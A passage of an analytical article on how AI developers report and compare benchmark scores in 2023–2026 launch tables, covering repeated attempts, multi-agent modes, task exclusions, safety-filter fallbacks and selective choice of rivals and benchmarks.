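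Developers sometimes change the number of attempts from one benchmark to the next. In its method note for Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google uses pass@1 by default but pass@8 for every model on CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter physics problems. Meta used pass@2 for Muse Spark on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and pass@5 on ZeroBench, a test of image understanding, to match the practice of a competition and a leaderboard. These are good reasons, and the comparison between models is fair if they all had the same number of attempts, but scores for different benchmarks in the same column don't mean the same thing.

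OpenAI uses another kind of repetition in the Astra post. Each score is the maximum at any effort level, according to a note below the tables. If a model were equally good at five levels and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the best of the five would be about 2.3 points too high on average. The bias would be smaller if one level were clearly better than the rest.

### From 32 samples to teams of agents

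When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported an MMLU score of 90.0%, just above the 89.8% estimated for human experts, and compared it with GPT-4's 86.4%. Small labels under the numbers showed that Google had used 32 samples for each question, while GPT-4's score came from a prompt with five worked examples. With the same five-example prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%.

Google's technical report also gave GPT-4's score with the 32-sample method, 87.3%. Gemini Ultra was about 2.7 points ahead with this method and 2.7 points behind with the other. Voting alone raised Gemini Ultra's score to only 85.0%. In Google's full method, the model used the most common answer if enough samples agreed, and otherwise answered without written reasoning. Google chose the agreement threshold using a separate set of questions.

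In February 2025, xAI published a chart of Grok 3's scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The bars for xAI's own models had a lighter section on top, which showed the score from a majority vote over 64 samples. With the vote, Grok 3 reached 93.3% and passed OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, but xAI showed no majority-vote score for o3-mini. TechCrunch reported that both Grok 3 reasoning models scored lower than o3-mini on single attempts. After OpenAI employees complained, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. Those charts compared OpenAI's own models with each other.

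For its high-compute SWE-bench Verified scores in 2025, Anthropic had Claude make several attempts at each task in parallel, discarded those that broke the project's existing tests, and used a scoring model to choose one of the rest. Unlike pass@k, this method doesn't use the answer key, so the result is closer to what a customer could get, although the scoring model was internal. Anthropic printed the ordinary and high-compute scores in the same cell of its launch tables, which makes the difference easy to see, and explained the method below.

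Recent products can make several attempts at a question before giving an answer. Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, from April 2026, generates multiple solutions, refines them over several rounds and combines them into one answer, and Meta grades only that answer. The tracking site AI Stats lists the mode at 58.4% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, just behind GPT-5.4 Pro at 58.7%. Meta's method note does not give the number of solutions or rounds, so readers cannot estimate the cost.

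For the June 2026 release, Anthropic gave two scores for Mythos 5 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. A single agent scored 88.0% with a limit of 10 million tokens. A lead agent that could create any number of helpers, each with its own limit of a million tokens, scored 93.3%. The summary table labels the scores "single-agent" and "multi-agent".

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary score | With more computing | What the extra computing paid for |
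|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, MMLU (2023) | 83.7% | 90.0% | 32 samples, with a vote if enough agreed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified (2025) | 63.7% | 70.3% | Parallel attempts, one chosen by a scoring model |
| Claude Opus 4, SWE-bench Verified (2025) | 72.5% | 79.4% | The same |
| Mythos 5, BrowseComp (2026) | 88.0% | 93.3% | A lead agent with helpers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, BrowseComp (2026) | 90.4% | 92.2% | Four agents |
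| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench (2026) | 88.0% | 99.2% | Four attempts, any of which could succeed |

### Scores on part of a benchmark

Both scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the table cover 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, because the other 11 did not work on Anthropic's machines. In 2025, OpenAI left out 23 tasks that did not work on its own machines and reported its scores on the remaining 477.

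In August 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Its score on all 500 would have been between 71.5%, if it had failed the other 23, and 76.1%, if it had solved them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks, so the order of the two models depends on tasks that OpenAI did not run. OpenAI had given more information when it launched GPT-4.1 in April, reporting both the model's score on the 477 tasks, 54.6%, and its score with the missing tasks counted as failures, 52.1%.

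In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic excluded 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. In those 34 tasks, the original program itself scored below 90% on the hidden tests. On the remaining 166, Mythos 5 passed 84% of the tests with one working session and 93% with up to five.

This exclusion is easier to defend than one made because the developer's machines failed. Even a perfect copy of the original would do badly on such tasks, and the rule does not depend on how Claude performed. Anthropic also applied the rule to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 79% to 88%. But Anthropic does not name the 34 tasks, so another developer would have to repeat the check to get the same set, and random test failures could produce a slightly different one. The 93% is not comparable with a score on all 200 tasks.

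Small exclusions hardly matter. Anthropic omitted 26 of 17,900 files from BenchCAD, a test of reconstructing three-dimensional parts in code, which is about 0.15%.

A developer can also put the condition in the benchmark's name. One row in the Astra post is called "OSWorld 2.0 (v2026.08.08, offline set, partial score)". OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access and gave credit for partly finished work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in this row, compared with 62.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in July. Readers can tell from the longer name that they shouldn't treat the two figures as a trend.

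### Versions that users do not get

In April 2025, Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The rating put Maverick in second place. Meta mentioned in a footnote to the launch material that it had tested an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation. The version people could download was different. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules. When it later tested the released version, that version ranked 32nd. Meta's footnote was accurate, but readers could not tell from it that the released version would rank 30 places lower.

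On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the restricted Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and the public Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Safety filters account for the gap. When they fire, Opus 4.8 takes over the task, which happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. If Fable 5 had 445 trials, as Mythos 5 did, Opus 4.8 took over in 93 of them, yet Fable 5 failed only 16 or 17 more trials than Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 therefore probably completed most of the tasks it took over.

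In its launch post, Anthropic said that fallbacks occur in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is a poor guide to benchmarks, which often concentrate on difficult technical subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects the rates that outside testers found. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, a testing company, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

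The score also depends on how a customer connects to the model. When a request is flagged, Anthropic's own apps switch to Opus 4.8 automatically. The API, which lets other software use the model, returns a refusal unless the developer has turned on this fallback. Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model came second with 93.18% when the fallback was on, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index by only 0.22 points.

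Anthropic's summary table has no Fable 5 score for several benchmarks that the filters might affect. The company published no separate ProgramBench result for Fable 5 because its cybersecurity filter blocks that kind of task. It reported that Fable 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on FigQA, which asks about figures in biology papers, but did not give the score.

The opening of OpenAI's Astra post includes a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Much further down, OpenAI explains that it ran the test without the public product's safeguards, and that the public Astra refuses to write even demonstration attacks. Testing without safeguards makes sense for measuring danger, but a customer who reads only the opening could expect an ability that OpenAI has blocked.

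Other differences are smaller. OpenAI notes that it ran its models in a research environment or through the API, and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because of its instructions and tools. Anthropic's ProgramBench figures for Opus 4.8 come from a version saved shortly before training ended. Neither company says how much these differences matter.

### Scores that outsiders cannot reproduce

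A developer can run its own model in ways that the public interface does not allow. The Fable 5 card lists Mythos 5 at 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Thirteen pages after the table, Anthropic adds that nobody could reproduce this score through the public API, because some questions take longer than the API's one-hour limit. Anthropic doesn't say how many questions exceed the limit, so a reader can't estimate what score a customer would get.

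Anthropic reported GraphWalks better, giving problems that exceed customers' input limit their own rows in the detailed results. Mythos 5 scored 79.4% and 97.5% on the two types of these longer problems. The summary table includes only problems that fit within the limit.

A headline score can depend on how fast the model runs. For the July launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the model on ExploitGym, a test of writing cyberattacks, using an early version of its API that produces text faster than the public one. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports success rates of 24.9% with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with a six-hour limit. When OpenAI converted the running times to the public API's speed, some exceeded the limits, so those attempts would have run out of time on the ordinary service, although OpenAI also sells faster processing.

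Anthropic included a score in its summary table that it could not reproduce. Surge AI, which made the document-reading test GDP.pdf, ran Fable 5 and reported that the model met every requirement on 29.8% of the problems. Anthropic's own runs of Claude models gave lower results. Surge dropped files that were too large for the API and averaged only the runs that finished, whereas Anthropic shortened the files, which may explain part of the difference. Anthropic disclosed the problem but kept Surge's number in the table. A month later, OpenAI listed the same 29.8% beside 30.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that Anthropic could not reproduce it.

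### One score in the press and in a rival's table

Anthropic's card labels Mythos 5's two BrowseComp scores "single-agent" and "multi-agent." R&D World kept both labels when it copied the scores into its own table.

Anthropic published two BrowseComp scores for Mythos 5, 88% with one agent and 93.3% with several. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 table, published a month later, includes only the 88%. It lists two scores for OpenAI's own model, 90.4% for Sol and 92.2% for Sol Ultra, a setting in which four agents work in parallel. A footnote gives the number of agents, but the text of the post credits the 92.2% to "GPT‑5.6 Sol" and calls it a new state of the art, despite Anthropic's 93.3%. Sol led Mythos 5 by 2.4 points with one agent and trailed it by 1.1 points with several. The second comparison is rough because the multi-agent setups differed, but it is closer than comparing OpenAI's four agents with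 Anthropic's one.

By September, OpenAI's table no longer included multi-agent scores. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as state-of-the-art at browsing, with 91.5% on BrowseComp. That was the highest score in the table but lower than Sol Ultra's score in July. The claim is reasonable for single agents, but OpenAI did not say that it applied only to them.

The press reported the fallback qualifier less accurately. Anthropic's launch table used asterisks to mark scores on which Fable 5 was slightly behind Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* explained the asterisks in a picture caption, but its text gave Mythos 5's SWE-bench Pro score of 80.3% as Fable 5's. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) warned readers about "an asterisk you need to read" but displayed the same 80.3% at the top of the page. The discrepancy matters little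 because Fable 5 scored 80%.

The same habit caused a larger error on Terminal-Bench. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* mistakenly credits Fable 5 with 88.0%, as CodingFleet did. The article's preceding sentence combines Fable 5's own score for SWE-bench Verified with Mythos 5's score for SWE-bench Pro. AI Stats was more careful, listing Mythos 5's 64.5% on Humanity's Last Exam under both names but noting that the figure comes from a starred row. OpenAI later reported 63.8% for Fable 5 on that test, so the borrowed figure was probably close.

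Later in June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 with a Terminal-Bench chart that included both Claude models. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol under government access* correctly reported 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5 but left out the fallbacks. It also reported 91.9% for Sol Ultra, having explained in an earlier paragraph that this mode uses several agents. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) puts the label "multi-agent" next to Sol Ultra's name and gives Fable 5's fallback rate in a note.

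People who copy a score seem more likely to keep its condition when the condition is part of the model's name. AI Stats could hardly list "Muse Spark Contemplating" without telling readers that this was a special mode, and both news sites kept "Ultra". The name "Fable 5", by contrast, doesn't indicate that another model took over in a fifth of the trials. Even a condition in the name can be lost, as when OpenAI dropped "Ultra" in its own post.

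A reader who skips the footnotes in a company's results table can also overestimate a competitor's public model. OpenAI's September table lists Fable 5 at 28.4% on ExploitGym, but a footnote attributes the score to Mythos. The public Fable 5 has filters against this kind of work, and Anthropic reported that they kept it from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks.

### Why developers publish these scores

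The main argument for high-compute scores is that they show what a model can do when users pay more. OpenAI makes this case for Ultra, which uses more tokens to get better results in less time on demanding tasks. Some ChatGPT subscribers can select Ultra, and developers can build something similar through a test version of the API. For these customers, Ultra's four-agent score is at least as relevant as a single-agent score.

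Anthropic's BrowseComp results give the argument some support. A team of ten agents, each limited to a million tokens, scored 4.2 points more than one agent with a limit of 10 million, so a higher token limit does not fully explain the gain. Anthropic estimates that the team was also 2.7 times as fast. The estimate combines fixed rates for reading and writing tokens with the measured time for tools, so a customer's actual waiting time could differ.

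Using ten agents helped mainly on hard problems. On those that earlier Claude models solved less than half the time, ten agents finished the typical problem 1.6 times as fast as one agent. On easier problems, they worked at 0.8 times the speed of one agent because they spent time coordinating. Token use rose with the number of agents, so a customer with mostly routine questions would pay more and often wait longer.

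High-compute scores can also indicate how models will soon perform in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, nearly matches GPT-5.5's peak performance on knowledge work at less than half the estimated cost. In security research, even pass@k can be the right measure, because an attacker who tries four times needs only one attack to work and can easily check which one did.

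These arguments justify publishing the scores, but not comparing them with a rival's single attempt. They also depend on the reader knowing how much extra computing was used. In 2026, both companies published charts that plot BrowseComp scores against the time or tokens used, with one agent and with several. Readers can therefore see how much extra computing was used and how much it added to the score.

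## Which rival models and benchmarks a comparison table includes

In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra ranks first on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long programming tasks, with 74.1%. Meta had published a score of 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 earlier the same week, but OpenAI's table does not include Muse Spark. Even when every score in a table is accurate, the ranking depends on which models and benchmarks the developer includes.

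### Four launches in one week

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Google and Meta released models on September 2, when OpenAI had only promised to release Astra soon, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Astra came out last, and by September 5 Marie (2026) was comparing all four sets of results in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*.

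The table below lists the columns each developer chose for its comparison table. Anthropic's come from the summary table in its system card. Google's come from *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026), which describes Google's launch table in writing. The last two columns of the table below cover only the more prominent omissions.

| New model | Own models | Rivals included | Earlier rivals left out | Rivals left out that were days old |
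|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fable 5, Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash, Muse Spark 1.2, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Opus 5, Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Muse Spark 1.2, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Fable 5.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Spark 1.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 | Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Fable 5.1 |
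| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Muse Spark 1.3 |

Release dates explain some of the gaps. Anthropic could not have included Astra, so its table shows Fable 5.1 leading OpenAI's best available model by 18.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A few days later, Astra scored 57.9% on that test, 2.1 points above Fable 5.1. Google and Meta had one day to add Fable 5.1, and neither did. Both also left out Fable 5, released in June, but included Anthropic's newer Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 63.1 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Fable 5 scored 62.1, so Google and Meta did not pick the weaker of the two.

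OpenAI lists a score for Fable 5.1 on its own database migration tasks, so it probably tested the model within days of its release. It also included Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out on the same day as Muse Spark 1.3, so lack of time is a weak explanation for leaving out Muse Spark. The omission changes which model comes first on DeepSWE, but the difference is only 1.3 points, and Marie points out that the four launch scores do not come from one controlled experiment.

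### What different columns can support

A column for the developer's previous model supports a claim of progress and helps existing customers decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't help new customers choose between developers. The comparison can also combine the effect of a better model with that of a more expensive setting. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reports DeepSWE scores of 75.4% for the new model and 55.0% for Muse Spark 1.2. The column headings list "max" effort for the new model and "xhigh" for the old one, so some of the 20-point difference may come from extra thinking.

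The previous model is an even less useful reference point when the developer reports only the difference in scores. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports automated safety results as changes from Gemini 3.7 Flash. The score on the multilingual test, where lower is better, rose by 5.4 percentage points. Readers cannot tell whether it rose from something like 1% to 6.4% or from something like 40% to 45.4%, which would be very different results.

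Comparisons with expensive rivals are useful to a developer selling a cheap model. Gemini 3.8 Flash launched at $3.75 per million output tokens, compared with $10 to $25 for the four rivals in its table. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* claims that the model often approaches the performance of higher-cost frontier models. These rivals are the right comparison for that claim, but they don't show whether another cheap model would do just as well.

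Google's main table leaves out two cheap rivals, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, although Google included both in a separate chart on prompt injection. In that chart, attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time against Luna and 60.1% against DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 5.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Pro's output price as $1.98 at off-peak times and $3.96 at peak times, so a customer choosing on price would probably have wanted to see it in the main table.

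Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, a methodology note for a cheap model, compares the model with rivals including GPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Grok 4.1 Fast, all of them small or fast versions. This comparison supports a claim to be the best value among cheap models, but it doesn't show how much ability a customer gives up by not buying a flagship.

None of the four September tables has a column for an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Such a column would help customers judge whether a paid service is worth its price. Conversely, a developer can compare an open-weight model only with other open-weight models and claim that it leads them, leaving out the best closed models.

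Outside testers can avoid some of this by fixing the comparison group in advance. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* explains that the company compares open-weight models with others of similar size, and closed models with all models in the same price range. The price ranges are wide, with everything above $1 per million tokens in one group, but the company does not choose a new group to suit each release.

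### The case for and against the Opus 5.5 table

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) criticized the launch table for comparing the model with its predecessor, Opus 5, on nine benchmarks. Franzen writes that Opus 5.5 also largely exceeds Fable 5.1 on the benchmarks, so the table may have included that model too. Both are Anthropic's own models. GPT-6 Astra had been out for more than two weeks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 for almost three, so Anthropic had time to include them.

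Astra's launch scores give a rough idea of what another column would have added.

| Benchmark | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3% | 66.4% | 57.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 29.0% | 58.7% | 64.6% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 48.0% | 54.4% | 53.3% |
| AutomationBench | 26.9% | 40.0% | 41.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 63.6% | 67.7% | 57.2% |

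Opus 5.5 is ahead on three of the five benchmarks and behind on two. The gaps on FrontierCode and AutomationBench are so small that differences in testing could explain them. Anthropic therefore had no obvious weakness to hide, but readers would have learned from a comparison that Astra was better at scientific work.

Maier mainly objects to the Opus 5 column. The launch page mentions testing at maximum effort but, in Maier's reading, does not give the effort level for Opus 5. Maier found the doubling on Terminal-Bench-Science suspicious and suggested that Anthropic might have tested Opus 5 under unfavorable conditions.

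Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card gives the same 52.3% for Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with maximum effort and 15 trials per task, and the public leaderboard lists 51.8%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI's table lists Opus 5 at 30.0%, slightly higher than Anthropic's own figure. Large jumps on that benchmark were common in September. For example, OpenAI's score rose from 22.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 64.6% with Astra.

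FrontierCode gives Maier more support. Anthropic's table lists Opus 5 at 48.0%, but OpenAI, which reports each model's best score at any effort level, lists it at 53.4%. More effort can lower scores on this benchmark because the grader fails solutions that change files outside the task, which is why Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. If Anthropic ran Opus 5 at maximum effort, Opus 5.5's 6.4-point gain is a fair comparison at that setting. Against Opus 5's best score, the gain would be one point, though Opus 5.5 might also do better at another setting.

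The best argument for Anthropic's design is that a company can test two of its own models in the same way, because it knows which settings suit them and does not have to guess how to run a competitor's product. The table also gives Opus 5 customers the comparison they needed to decide whether to switch. Maier acknowledges that the table avoids another common fault, choosing a weak competitor.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. A comparison with Anthropic's own models is enough to support those claims. But the post also calls Opus 5.5 "the new leading model", which the launch table cannot support because it includes no competitors' models. Better support for that claim comes from Artificial Analysis, which ran its own tests and ranked Opus 5.5 first among 212 models in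 its class.

### Choosing the benchmarks

The choice of benchmarks can matter more than the choice of rival models. Gemini 3.8 Flash is 6.3 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE but 36.7 points behind it on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Google included both tests, but a table with only one of them would give a very different impression of the two models.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) showed that choosing different tasks from widely used test collections could change which methods looked best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined selective reporting of models and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Neither study could count the benchmarks that companies run but leave out of their launch tables, because companies keep those results private.

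Readers can partly check what the summary table in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card leaves out, because the card's capabilities chapter covers many more benchmarks. The table omits DeepSWE, on which Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, below the 69.9% that OpenAI lists for Fable 5. The section on DeepSWE gives no other model's score, and in it Anthropic argues that the benchmark's hidden tests sometimes reject valid solutions. The table also omits FrontierCode, where Fable 5.1 scored 2.6 points lower than Fable 5 on the main set.

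Anthropic also left out FrontierSWE v2, on which Fable 5.1 had the highest score of any model tested, so not all of its omissions look convenient. The table also includes five rows, out of 14, in which Fable 5.1 is not the best model. Opus 5 beats it in three of them, two versions of SWE-bench and ARC-AGI-2. The launch table may have been more selective. Zeeb's *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 finishes ahead of Opus 5 in every category of the launch announcement, which could be true only if Anthropic left those three rows out.

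Developers have good reason to drop saturated benchmarks. OpenAI still reports GPQA Diamond for Astra, and all six models in that row score between 92.6% and 96.0%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so about seven questions separate the first model from the last. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card has no section on GPQA Diamond. But Campsie and colleagues point out that replacing an old test interrupts comparisons between releases. A reader who wants to know how much models have improved since 2024 needs developers to keep reporting some of the old tests.

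OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently. More than half had faulty tests or descriptions. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, so a higher score might reflect only more exposure to the answers. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By September, OpenAI's launch table did not include SWE-bench Pro, and the Astra post does not explain why. In Anthropic's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 16.6 points below Fable 5.1 on that benchmark. A reader could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI omitted SWE-bench Pro because of that gap, though it may have had technical objections, as it did to SWE-bench Verified.

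Keeping an old version of a benchmark can also hide differences between models. Meta reported Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie at 88.8% and Opus 5 scores 86.7%. On version 4.0, which Anthropic and Google reported the same week, Opus 5 leads Sol by about 15 points. Meta's table has no 4.0 score for Muse Spark, so readers cannot tell whether it would score closer to Opus 5 or to Sol.

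Some developers replace existing benchmarks with their own. Astra solved every task in ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen the old software flaws in training. It sensibly built a new version from 20 flaws found between June and August 2026, and Astra's score fell to 39.0%. The older Sol scored 5.5%, but according to a footnote, a 300-turn limit held it back, and it reached 11.5% with fewer limits.

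Eight other rows in the Astra table are labeled "internal". Outsiders cannot rerun these tests, and OpenAI gives another company's score in only four of them. A developer could also design such a test, perhaps unintentionally, around what it trained its model to do. The developer's model can still lose, as Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did on Meta's internal test of following instructions, where it scored 57.8, behind Opus 5 (59.1) and Sol (60.5).

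### Blank cells

The Astra table has 40 rows, but most of the rival columns are partly empty.

| Model in OpenAI's table | Rows with a score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 |

Thirteen rows have no score for any other company's model. Twelve of them compare Astra only with Sol, and one lists Astra alone. Counting the rows in which Astra comes first therefore overstates how often it beat a competitor. Claude models score higher than Astra in five of the rows where OpenAI included them, among them Humanity's Last Exam and the Intelligence Index.

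A footnote explains some of the blanks. OpenAI left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because the models refused most of the questions. This is useful to a biologist choosing a model, and it would be easier to find if the cells were marked "refused" instead of with a dash. The footnote does not cover Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also have dashes in those rows.

Anthropic's summary table has five blanks for GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model in the table from another company. Anthropic generally takes competitors' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards, so a blank may mean only that it found no suitable figure. But Anthropic also bolds the best score in each row, and in those five rows the bold score can only be a Claude model's. Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 has the best score in nine rows, including two for Humanity's Last Exam in which GPT-5.6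 Sol has no score.

Leaving a rival's score blank does not always favor the developer's own model. One of the five blank cells is for HealthBench Professional, on which OpenAI later listed Sol at 60.5%. Anthropic reported 62.1% for its new model, so filling the cell with OpenAI's number would have given Anthropic another win.

### How many benchmarks the tables share

The computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 is the only benchmark that appears in all four of the early September tables, and OpenAI used only its offline tasks. Opus 5 scores 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables, 70.2% in OpenAI's and 68.3% in Meta's. These scores all include credit for partly finished work.

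The overlap between pairs of tables is larger but still small. The counts below treat different versions of a benchmark as different benchmarks, so Humanity's Last Exam, for example, does not match HLE-Verified, which Google uses. The counts include OpenAI's OSWorld subset. Anthropic's and Google's tables each cover 13 benchmarks, and Meta's covers ten.

| | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
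| Anthropic | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Google | | 4 | 3 |
| Meta | | | 4 |

Four benchmarks appear in three of the tables: DeepSWE v1.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench and GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work. Benchmarks listed under the same name may not be the same test. Opus 5 scores 26.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, a difference Marie considers too large to reflect the model's ability alone.

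Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on the same day at similar prices, but neither company's table includes the other's model. A customer choosing between them would have to combine the two tables. Muse Spark is ahead on DeepSWE (75.4% to 73.7%), OSWorld 2.0 (66.9% to 59.0%) and GDPval-AA v2 (1754 to 1545), and Gemini is ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89.4% to 88.8%). The leads on OSWorld and GDPval-AA are large enough to be worth checking. Google's table also has Gemini scores for legal work, finance and video, but Meta's has no Muse Spark scores in those areas.

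## Where the rivals' scores come from

A developer can copy a rival model's score from the rival's developer, copy it from a public leaderboard, or run the benchmark itself. Most developers do all three, often in the same table, and the results can differ widely. In the first week of September 2026, developers published three different scores for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 and two on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

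### How each source can help or hurt a rival

A score copied from a rival developer's own report usually shows the rival's model at its best, because the developer knows which settings suit the model and has an incentive to use them. But the score may come from a slightly different test. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI and Anthropic have left different tasks out of that benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research group, runs a third selection of 484 tasks. A table that put these scores in one row would compare results on three different sets of tasks.

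Self-reported scores also go out of date. Anthropic released Opus 5 in late July and replaced the model's OSWorld 2.0 scores on September 1 because the tasks and grading had changed. Anyone who copied the original scores after that date had outdated numbers.

Leaderboards have an advantage because one organization, usually with no model of its own to sell, tests every model in much the same way. On the DeepSWE leaderboard, for example, every model runs in the mini-SWE-agent harness and attempts the full set of programming tasks four times, according to Epoch AI. The organization's choices can still lower a particular model's score. On Toolathlon, a test of office and research tools, the public leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 76.2%, but Anthropic measured 79.9%. In 11 of the leaderboard's 324 runs, the harness produced no attempt, and the leaderboard counted these runs as failures. Without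 them, the score would be about 78.9%. A competitor that copied the leaderboard score in good faith would report almost four points less than Anthropic measured.

The gap can be larger when the leaderboard uses a different input format. OfficeQA Pro asks questions about old US Treasury documents. Databricks, which created the test, gave Fable 5 the pages as images and reported 57.9%. Anthropic reported 67.1% for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, after giving it the extracted text.

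Outside testers may also have run a rival at a lower effort setting. For Chartography, which tests how well models read specialized charts, Anthropic compares Claude models' scores at maximum effort with rivals' scores published by the benchmark's maker, Surge AI. Surge AI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort but Gemini 3.7 Flash only at medium.

A developer that tests its rivals can give every model the same tasks, tools and grader, and can produce scores that nobody else has reported. But it has less experience with the rivals' models. In its method note for the first Muse Spark, Meta warned that its agent tools and prompts might not suit other companies' models, so the results might not reflect those models' best performance. Runs can also fail for technical reasons. When Google tested rivals for its Gemini 3 Deep Think release, Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty responses on two science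 and mathematics olympiads, and connection timeouts disrupted GPT-5.2 on programming contests. Google left these results out, which was fairer than counting them as failures.

A careful tester can also raise a rival's score. Anthropic noticed that GPT-5.5 was getting errors on BenchCAD because it returned equivalent geometry in a form the grader did not accept. Anthropic changed the grader to accept that form, and the benchmark's public code now includes the fix.

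The choice of grader can change how close the scores in a comparison look. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a set of conversations written by physicians, and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader.

| Model | Anthropic's score | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | 58.1% |
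| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 56.4% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% in OpenAI's table, 2.5 points ahead of Fable 5. Using Anthropic's score for Fable 5 would reduce the lead to 0.1 points. OpenAI had a good reason not to copy Anthropic's scores, because doing so would have put results from two graders in one row. However, readers cannot tell whether either grader, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.8, favors answers written in the style of its own developer's models.

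### The written rules

Google, Meta and Anthropic have each published a general rule for where rivals' scores come from, but OpenAI's post on GPT-6 Astra has only footnotes on particular benchmarks.

| Developer | Usual source of a rival's score | Exceptions |
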